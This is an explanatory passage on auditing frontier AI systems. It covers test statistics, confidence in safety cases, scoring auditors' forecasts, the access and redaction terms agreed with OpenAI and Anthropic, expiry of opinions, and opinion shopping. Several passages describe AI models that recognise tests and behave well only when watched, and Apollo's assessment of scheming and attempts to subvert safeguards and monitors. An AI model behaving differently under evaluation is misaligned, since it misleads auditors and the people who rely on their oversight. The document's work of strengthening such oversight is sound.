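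The rule requires independent tests. If an auditor reaches 300 tests by running ten prompts 30 times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the auditor learns little more than ten tests would show. The upper bound is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Auditors should therefore publish the number of distinct tests as well as the total.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Attackers look for requests that work, rather than choosing them at random, and try again when one fails. Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For a safeguard against determined attackers, the auditor should report the testers' skill and effort as well as the number of failed attempts.

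The rule of three does not give a valid limit on a model's failure rate in real use if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real uses but recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail only about 1 test in 2,000. An auditor who ran 300 tests would see no failures about 86 per cent of the time and, using the rule, would report a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. Even 3,000 tests would show no failures about 22 per cent of the time.

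An auditor who reports a confidence level has to state the assumption it depends on. A useful conclusion might read: "The model made no attempt to reach the internet in 300 varied tests. If it behaves the same way in ordinary use, we are 95 per cent confident that it makes such attempts in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. We could not rule out that it recognised that it was being tested." This is longer than "we found no failures", but a board could act on it, for example by paying for tests that are harder to recognise.

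### Confidence in a safety case

The developer of a frontier model may combine failure rates with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An auditor then has to decide how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model wasn't capable enough to be misused for cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt helped improve the argument. They also proposed having language models act as a panel of experts that estimates how much confidence each basic claim deserves. That would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate, because the models might share blind spots.

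Doubt about whether a safety argument is sound can add more to the overall risk than the developer's own estimate does. Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and an auditor is 95 per cent sure that the reasoning is sound. If it is unsound, the auditor thinks the risk could be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the reasoning is wrong.

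The sentence "We are 95 per cent confident that the risk is very low" can be dangerously reassuring, because most of the total risk may come from the 5 per cent chance that the argument behind it is wrong. In that case, halving the auditor's doubt would nearly halve the total risk, while making the developer's calculated risk ten times smaller would hardly change it. The auditor should therefore also tell readers how bad the risk could be if the argument fails, and which assumption is most likely to make it fail.

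### Scoring auditors' forecasts

Readers can tell whether an auditor's "95 per cent" deserves trust only by checking the auditor's record. An auditor is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the statements made with 95 per cent confidence prove true, about 80 per cent of those made with 80 per cent confidence, and so on. To build such a record, an auditor has to make statements clear enough to be proved wrong. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence similarly tells intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of error.

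The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is a simple way to grade forecasts. Each forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Here are two imaginary auditors' forecasts for the six months after an audit, with the squared differences in brackets.

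| Event | Outcome | Cautious auditor | Bold auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the biological filter | Happened | 80% (0.04) | 100% (0) |
| A later audit reverses the finding on model weights | Didn't happen | 10% (0.01) | 0% (0) |
| The developer fixes a login flaw on time | Happened | 70% (0.09) | 100% (0) |
| A new model fails the isolation test | Happened | 40% (0.36) | 0% (1) |
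| **Brier score** | | **0.125** | **0.25** |

The bold auditor was right about three of the four events, yet scored no better than someone who answered "50 per cent" every time. Squaring the differences penalises confident mistakes heavily and rewards auditors for stating the probability they believe. An auditor who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, compared with 0.25 for saying 50 per cent and 0.30 for saying 100 per cent.

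Four forecasts are too few to show whether an auditor is well calibrated, so auditors should publish their records over several years. If 41 of an auditor's 50 findings at 90 per cent confidence held up, the auditor looks overconfident, since the expected number is 45. But a perfectly calibrated auditor would do that badly or worse about 6 per cent of the time. If 164 of 200 held up, which is the same proportion, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

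Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts how the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency wondered in the 1970s why its analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. One difference is that weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to score forecasts of them, so auditors have to forecast nearer events like those in the table. It is especially useful to forecast whether a later audit will reverse a finding, because an auditor can attach a probability to every major finding and a regulator can have another firm re-examine a random sample.

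Auditors could still improve their scores by choosing easy questions. If later audits reverse only 10 per cent of findings, an auditor who gives every finding a 10 per cent chance of reversal will score about 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual cases. That is much better than the 0.25 an auditor would get by always answering 50 per cent. Readers should therefore compare each auditor's score with the score from giving every finding the average reversal rate. A regulator or professional body should also choose the questions, so that auditors can't select only those with near-certain answers.

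A later audit can also be wrong. If both firms use tests that the model recognises, the later firm will confirm the earlier one's mistake, and the earlier firm's score will improve. Auditors should therefore also forecast events in ordinary use, such as how many serious incidents customers will report over the next six months, because those forecasts can be proved wrong even when the model passes every test.

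## Denied access, redactions and expiry

Even an auditor with a good forecasting record can mislead readers who don't know what evidence is missing or out of date. The company may withhold some evidence from the auditor, or share it but not let the auditor publish it. It may also change the model a week after the auditor leaves. Readers can allow for these gaps only if the opinion describes them.

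### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme (covertly work against their developers). According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists four claims that Apollo will assess in two stages: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that hard tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected models, some unreleased, along with training data, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

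In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the work as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and wasn't enough to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

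The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Chen described the initial access and Meinke described the full scope. But the announcement promised several models and monitoring records even for the first stage, so if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo is getting less than that.

The other assessors also work under tight limits. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read staff Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,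 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to the "employee-like" access that Altman promised.

### A narrower claim, a qualification or a disclaimer

An auditor who can't get evidence should ask again and look for a substitute, as in the earlier example of the withheld test logs. If that fails, the auditor can narrow the claim, qualify the opinion or decline to give one. For Apollo, the right choice would depend on the claim.

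| Claim | What one part of one model's training could show | Suitable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Whether that part did | A narrower claim about that part, and a disclaimer on the rest |
| Hard tests don't provoke subversion | Something about that model, if Apollo can run its own tests on it | A narrower claim about that model |
| Models haven't attempted subversion inside OpenAI | Almost nothing | A disclaimer |
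| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Whether the reasoning in that part of training is readable | At most a narrower claim |

A qualification would suit a much smaller gap. If Apollo received all the records for six models except one week of one model's monitoring logs, it could reasonably give a conclusion on all six "except for the possible effects" of the missing week.

Narrowing the claim is honest when both sides agree to it before the work starts and the report's title is as narrow as its conclusion. It is riskier once the work has begun, because a clean opinion on a small claim can hide a refusal on a large one. An auditor should therefore print the original list of claims and give a conclusion on each, even if most are disclaimers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits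 on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. Readers should be told if that happens, even though it would be a disappointing outcome for four months' work.

It also matters who chooses which parts the auditor sees. Suppose training has 20 parts and 5 of them reward bad behaviour. An auditor who picks 4 parts at random has a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. If the company picks the 4 parts and knows where the problems are, the chance may be zero, even though the two reports could describe the same amount of work.

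METR's separate assessment at OpenAI partly avoids this problem. According to the announcement, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run leaves OpenAI little room to pick a flattering one, although METR could still miss a problem in a smaller run.

### Reporting refusals

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six-week pilot, and will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Every auditor should do the same, because readers can learn something from a refusal even though it isn't proof of anything.

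Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. Suppose also that a developer with something to hide would refuse a particular request 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent one would refuse it 30 per cent of the time to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the reader should raise the estimate to 33 per cent. That would justify a closer look from a regulator, but it is far too low to support an adverse opinion.

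Announcing an audit publicly also makes withdrawing from it more useful, because outsiders will notice. Apollo announced its pilot at the start, and OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. Meinke's complaint shows the value of these rights, since outsiders learned of the disagreement within weeks instead of finding an unusually short report in the spring.

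What employees say in conversation is harder to report. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or guessing about another team's work. But a company will be least willing to confirm the most embarrassing remarks. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

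Under the international auditing standards, a financial auditor must decline to give an opinion if managers refuse to confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information. AI auditors could ask developers for the same confirmation. A developer that had held back logs would then have to supply them, lie, or refuse to sign, and each of these would be more informative than the developer saying nothing.

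### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had far fewer problems with access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

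Readers can see some of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

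Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether any findings depended significantly on that material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

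A table like that is much better than a general warning. "We redacted some confidential information" could refer to the name of a computer cluster or to the only evidence for the main finding. With the table, readers who know the field can see which steps of the argument they have to take on trust, and a regulator with legal powers knows what to ask for.

Few people will read the table, however. AP (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks and was highly uncertain. Auditors should assume that others will repeat one sentence of their report, and should mention the redactions in that sentence: "We estimate, largely from evidence we can't publish, that the company is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks."

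### The bargaining over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

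The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's further reason for secrecy is that some safety information could help malicious actors.

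Both concerns are legitimate but hard to separate from the subject of the audit. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as their most important intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment is a clear example, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to a competitor for the same reason that they alarm people who worry about the speed of AI development.

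The published terms of four assessments show how much the balance varies.

| Assessment | What the company may remove | What the assessor may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review of 20 October | Anything, including the whole review | That Anthropic had these rights and redacted nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of 5 November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
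| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

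A veto is worse than a right to redact, even if the company never appears to use it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check and made only minor changes in response to feedback. That is reassuring about one review. But suppose a company with a veto commissions 20 reviews, 8 of them critical, and blocks half of the critical ones. Readers then see 16 reviews, 4 of them critical, so the critical share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The reviewers can truthfully state in all 16 that the company redacted nothing.

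The limit on what Transluce can publish creates a similar problem. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only for released models. If it found dangerous behaviour in the internal model and none in the released ones, its public findings could be both favourable and accurate. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For everyone else, the report should state beside the conclusion that Transluce also examined a model it can't discuss. That statement should appear whatever the results were, because including it only after finding a problem would reveal the finding.

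OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense if an attacker could exploit the problem, as with other security flaws, but it makes less sense if the finding is, for example, that a safety committee never met. A fixed deadline would prevent a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely.

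### What AEF-1 adds

The idea behind AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, is that evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write AEF-1 and describes how it applies the standard.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so publicly. It also discloses who paid and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

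These rules would have prevented the hidden vetoes in the example above. They do less to secure access, because an evaluator who sees very little can comply by disclosing that. A customer should therefore treat "conducted under AEF-1" as evidence that the report is candid about its limits, and then read what those limits were. Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot in the final report.

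### Vouching for evidence that readers can't see

The accountants' categories don't cover METR's position in November. METR had plenty of evidence, though its readers did not, so neither a disclaimer nor a qualification for missing evidence would have been accurate.

Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but they do see the accounts, and anyone can look up the accounting rules. The nearest accounting practice is a report on summary accounts, in which the auditor states that the summary is consistent with the full accounts. Readers can normally get the full accounts, whereas the public can't get METR's full version.

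An auditor could still try to fill the gap by stating that the published summary is fair, meaning that a reader who saw everything would reach about the same conclusion with about the same confidence. METR made a weaker statement of this kind in its report on AI agents at four companies, writing that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Suppose an auditor has ten indicators of whether a developer has crossed a warning threshold. Six suggest that it has and four suggest that it hasn't. The developer redacts five of the six worrying ones for genuine commercial reasons, so readers see one indicator for a crossing and four against. An honest auditor could not call that summary fair, and would have to write that the published evidence understates the case for a crossing. That statement corrects the false impression without revealing any secrets.

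The statement works well there because the auditor only has to count. It works less well when the evidence is open to interpretation, as METR says much of what Anthropic redacted was. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it. An auditor who tells readers they would agree with such a judgment is guessing how they would interpret the evidence. Cotra argues more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and a fairness statement is a judgment that readers can't check.

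It would help if the auditor showed the unredacted evidence to another firm or a regulator, which then published its own view of whether the summary was fair. OpenAI's board committee will see Transluce's full findings, but it oversees the company and doesn't have to publish a view. Before setting a premium, an insurer with enough business to offer could ask to see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement, but a hospital usually couldn't.

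An auditor can judge whether a summary is fair without judging whether the company had good reason to redact. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving out non-public evidence was appropriate. An auditor who has reviewed this should say so, because readers will treat a redaction differently if the auditor agrees that publishing the material would help a weapons maker.

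A fairness statement therefore partly makes up for the evidence readers can't see. It should come with a label such as "restricted evidence" beside the conclusion, a list of the kinds of evidence withheld, and the auditor's view of whether the redactions make the published case look stronger or weaker. That may be enough when the redacted material is mainly logs, counts and dates, but if it consists of contested judgments, readers should give the conclusion less weight until someone else has seen the evidence.

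### A date, a period or a repeated test

Even a complete opinion describes the past, whether it covers a single date, as a SOC 2 Type 1 report does, or a period, as a Type 2 report does. In the earlier example, for 11 days of the year any employee could download a model's weights. An auditor who checked the controls on one random day that year would have had a 3 per cent chance of noticing, rising to about 55 per cent with a sample of 25 days from across the year.

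A conclusion covering a period is clearly better for a control that is supposed to work every day. A conclusion about a single date can be enough for a question about one decision, such as whether a committee had reviewed a model's test results before release. Neither covers the time after the audit. Companies with an old SOC 2 report often give customers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since, but the company, not the auditor, signs that letter.

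The gap matters more when the subject changes quickly. METR agreed on 5 November that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had been low. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as 32 weeks used to. METR helpfully put the July date in its main conclusion, since many readers would otherwise have assumed that the conclusion applied to November's models.

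The simplest remedy is to test more often. Under the AICPA and AIUC's joint package, which includes AIUC-1 certification, AI agents are retested every quarter. This is a real improvement on an annual certificate, but if a developer updates its agent every month, quarterly tests will cover only four of the twelve versions it releases in a year. A version released the day after a test could be in use for almost three months before anyone outside the company examines it.

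The number of updates since an audit is a better guide to whether its conclusion still holds than the number of months. Suppose a clean opinion leaves a 3 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and each later update has an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing one. The chance of a flaw is 21 per cent after four updates and 42 per cent after ten. A developer that updates monthly reaches 21 per cent in four months and one that updates weekly reaches it in four weeks, so a one-year expiry date would be too long for both.

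### Changes that should end an opinion

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who proposed the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour downgrading an opinion automatically after a material change. That is more sensible than a fixed expiry date alone, but "material" needs a definition here too. A workable test is whether the change removes something the conclusion relied on. Under this test, an update can end one conclusion without ending another.

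| Change | Conclusion on how the model behaves | Conclusion on who can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Lapses | Stands, if the same controls protect the new weights |
| The model gets a new tool or wider permissions | Lapses for uses that involve them | Stands, unless the tool can reach the weights |
| The developer loosens a filter | Lapses for the risks that the filter covers | Stands |
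| The developer moves the weights to another data centre | Stands | Lapses |
| Outsiders publish a new way around the safeguards | Lapses for that kind of attack until someone tests it | Stands |
| The developer redesigns the app's menus | Stands | Stands |

An opinion that a filter stops known attacks can become out of date as soon as someone discovers a better attack. The new attack is easy to overlook because the developer has changed nothing.

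Some updates are too small to justify a full audit. If an opinion expired after every minor round of training, frequently updated products would have no current opinion for most of the year. The auditor could agree in advance on a short set of tests for such updates. If the updated model passes, the conclusion remains valid, with a note that it now rests partly on the shorter tests. A model that recognises those tests could pass them by behaving differently than it does in normal use, so the auditor should vary them and still set a date for the next full audit.

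The developer will know about most changes first and has an obvious reason to call them immaterial, so it should have to report changes but not decide whether they matter. The opinion should list the changes that end each conclusion, and the developer should have to tell the auditor before making any of them, or within a day or two in an emergency. The affected conclusion would lapse at once and return only when the auditor confirmed it. If a conclusion instead stood until the auditor withdrew it, the developer would gain from every delay in answering the auditor's questions.

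The auditor isn't an ideal judge either, because the developer may be paying for the next audit. A regulator could settle disputed cases and check a sample of the changes that a developer hadn't reported. In a voluntary audit with no regulator, the auditor could at least publish a list of the changes it had been told about, so that customers who noticed a new feature could check whether the auditor knew about it.

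Auditors should label an opinion that has gone out of date differently from one that was wrong when they signed it. Financial auditors have no general duty to keep looking for new facts after they sign, but they must act if they learn of something that would have changed the opinion at the time. An AI auditor could mark an outdated opinion as "lapsed" and a mistaken one as "withdrawn". If an opinion has lapsed, a customer may only need to wait for the next test, but if it was withdrawn, the customer may have relied on a faulty safeguard for months and needs to check for damage. Saved copies of a report won't show these labels, so each report should link to a public page where the auditor keeps the current status of every conclusion.

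## Opinion shopping and pressure for favourable grades

Readers also need to know how the auditor got the job. A developer that can choose, replace or privately sound out auditors will tend to end up with a lenient one. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and it makes a favourable opinion less informative even if every auditor is honest.

### Three tries at a pass

Suppose 700 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and every auditor passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, with each auditor's mistakes independent of the others'. If each system is audited once, 690 pass, and about 91 per cent of those are safe. Now suppose any developer whose system fails can go to a second auditor and then a third, and publishes only a pass.

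| Who gave the pass | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first auditor | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| A second, after one fail | 63 | 48 | 57% |
| A third, after two fails | 6 | 38 | 14% |
| Any of the three | 699 | 146 | 83% |

A customer who sees only the word "pass" has to use the last row, where the share of unsafe systems is about double what it was with one audit. A customer who knew that two auditors had already failed the system would conclude it was probably unsafe. Hiding the fails does the damage, even though none of the auditors lied or lowered a standard.

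Many developers can find a lenient auditor by asking around, without failing an audit first. If one auditor is known to pass 95 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, and every developer hires it, only 79 per cent of the systems that pass are safe. That share is lower than with three tries at the stricter auditors, even though each developer has had only one audit and dismissed no auditor. Other auditors who want clients then have a reason to become known for leniency too.

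Companies can also have legitimate reasons to change auditors. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes a study of companies that moved to another office of the same accounting firm. They received more favourable opinions on whether they could stay in business, but the researchers found that the companies were mostly looking for more expertise, which could bring out better information. An AI developer might likewise have good reason to replace an audit team that didn't understand its system.

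### What researchers found in company accounts

Early American studies compared the last opinion from a dismissed auditor with the first opinion from its replacement. The new opinions were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they change auditors can easily miss opinion shopping. Imagine 100 struggling companies that dismiss their auditors. The old auditors gave 40 of them unfavourable opinions last year, and the new auditors give 40 this year. If the companies' finances have worsened, the old auditors might have given 50 this year, in which case switching spared ten companies an unfavourable opinion. The comparison also leaves out every company that kept its auditor because the auditor was lenient.

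Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tried to estimate the audit opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. Lennox used a statistical model to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched, then checked whether companies tended to choose the option with the lower chance. For example, a company with a 30 per cent chance under its present auditor and a 20 per cent chance under a new one has a reason to switch. British companies did tend to follow these incentives, and would have received more unfavourable opinions if they had decided the other way.

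*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to the United States from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of auditor dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting year than others, when managers could better predict the current auditor's opinion and a new auditor had less time to find problems. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals, but independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that disapproved. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out.

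Nobody can observe the opinion a dismissed auditor would have given, so these results depend on how well the model predicts it. A company might also know something favourable about itself that the model leaves out and a new auditor would recognise. The late timing and the committees' disapproval make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied Lennox's method to opinions on internal controls, the kind most relevant to AI. It used 11,846 annual observations of American companies between 2005 and 2011, and found that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly in cities where auditors competed hard for clients. Companies that dismissed their auditors in the second half of the year were more likely to be shopping than those that did so earlier.

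A co-author of that study, Michael Wilkins, told the American Accounting Association that shopping "can also drive a decision not to switch". An AI developer may likewise keep the same auditor for years because it found a lenient one early, even though this stability may make it look more trustworthy than a developer that changes auditors often.

Shopping for an audit opinion on internal controls is probably easier because the line between verdicts depends on judgment. A "material weakness" leads to an adverse opinion, but a less serious "significant deficiency" doesn't. Competent auditors can disagree about which of the two a flaw is, so a company can look for an auditor who is likely to choose the milder classification, without asking anyone to lie. Someone auditing an AI system has at least as much room for judgment when deciding whether a weak safeguard is "material".

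The evidence is weaker for going-concern warnings. Newton and colleagues found no sign that companies shopped to avoid them after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. But Compliance Week reports on a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, which found that they could still shop for an auditor less likely to issue a warning. The samples may explain the difference, because fewer than 1 per cent of the companies in the earlier study had a going-concern warning, so most had no reason to look for an auditor who wouldn't issue one.

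*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain successfully shopped for opinions by switching accounting firms, but found no evidence that they did so by switching partners within a firm. An earlier study found that companies in China did shop by switching partners. An AI audit register that lists only firms could therefore miss shopping within a firm if individual auditors there decide the verdict.

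Opinion shopping may get worse during booms. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on investor sentiment reports that shopping for clean control opinions is more common when investors are enthusiastic. AI developers are choosing their first auditors in such a period.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Companies shop for favourable ratings even though the scale has around 20 grades, from AAA down to default, which shows that replacing a pass mark with many grades does not end opinion shopping.

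Before the financial crisis, a borrower could see a credit rating agency's proposed rating and typically paid only if the agency published it. A borrower that disliked the rating could try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that there was a lot of this shopping and added, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired".

Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that even unbiased agencies can produce inflated ratings when borrowers choose which ratings to publish. Suppose a bond deserves 70 points out of 100, and three agencies rate it correctly on average. If their typical error is 2 points, the best of the three ratings will average about 72. If it is 10 points, the best will average about 78. Honest ratings differ more for complex assets, so borrowers gain more by publishing only the best one. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest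 that this is why shopping did so much harm when complicated mortgage products became common, although borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

Frontier AI is a complicated asset in the same sense, because two careful teams can get very different results by trying different attacks. A developer that is allowed to choose between their reports therefore has a lot to gain.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that may also inflate ratings on purpose. An agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the investment later defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, and others take them at face value. The agency inflates more when many investors are trusting and when defaults are unlikely, both of which are typical of booms.

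In Bolton and colleagues' model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one. Two published ratings would give investors more information, but a borrower can buy the better one and leave the other unpublished. Bolton and colleagues also find that making borrowers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it, but that preventing shopping also requires publishing every rating a borrower asks for. Because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard, somebody may have to check its methods.

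There is evidence that ratings were inflated. In a study that Bolton and colleagues summarise, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own credit models before rating complex debt products, and that the adjustments tended to raise the rating. Adjusting a crude model isn't necessarily wrong, but Griffin and Tang later found that, within one agency, the team that monitored ratings after publication judged more accurately than the team closer to the business, and that differences between the two teams' judgments predicted downgrades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites that later finding and a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the one paid by borrowers seemed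 to have more business at stake.

These studies show bias in favour of whoever pays, but none of them changed who paid and measured the effect. Duflo and colleagues did this in a trial with pollution auditors.

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

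The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable in practice. Some said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories in the trial's comparison group that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

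The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
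- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both. The figures below combine all the pollutants.

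| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Re-checks within the limit | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 37% | 10% |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 18% | 9% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. False reporting was worse for airborne particles. Auditors reported 73 per cent of readings just below the limit and 7 per cent above it, while the re-checks found 19 per cent just below and 59 per cent above.

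The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported significantly higher pollution under the new one. A better licensing test that removed a few dishonest firms would therefore not have fully solved the problem.

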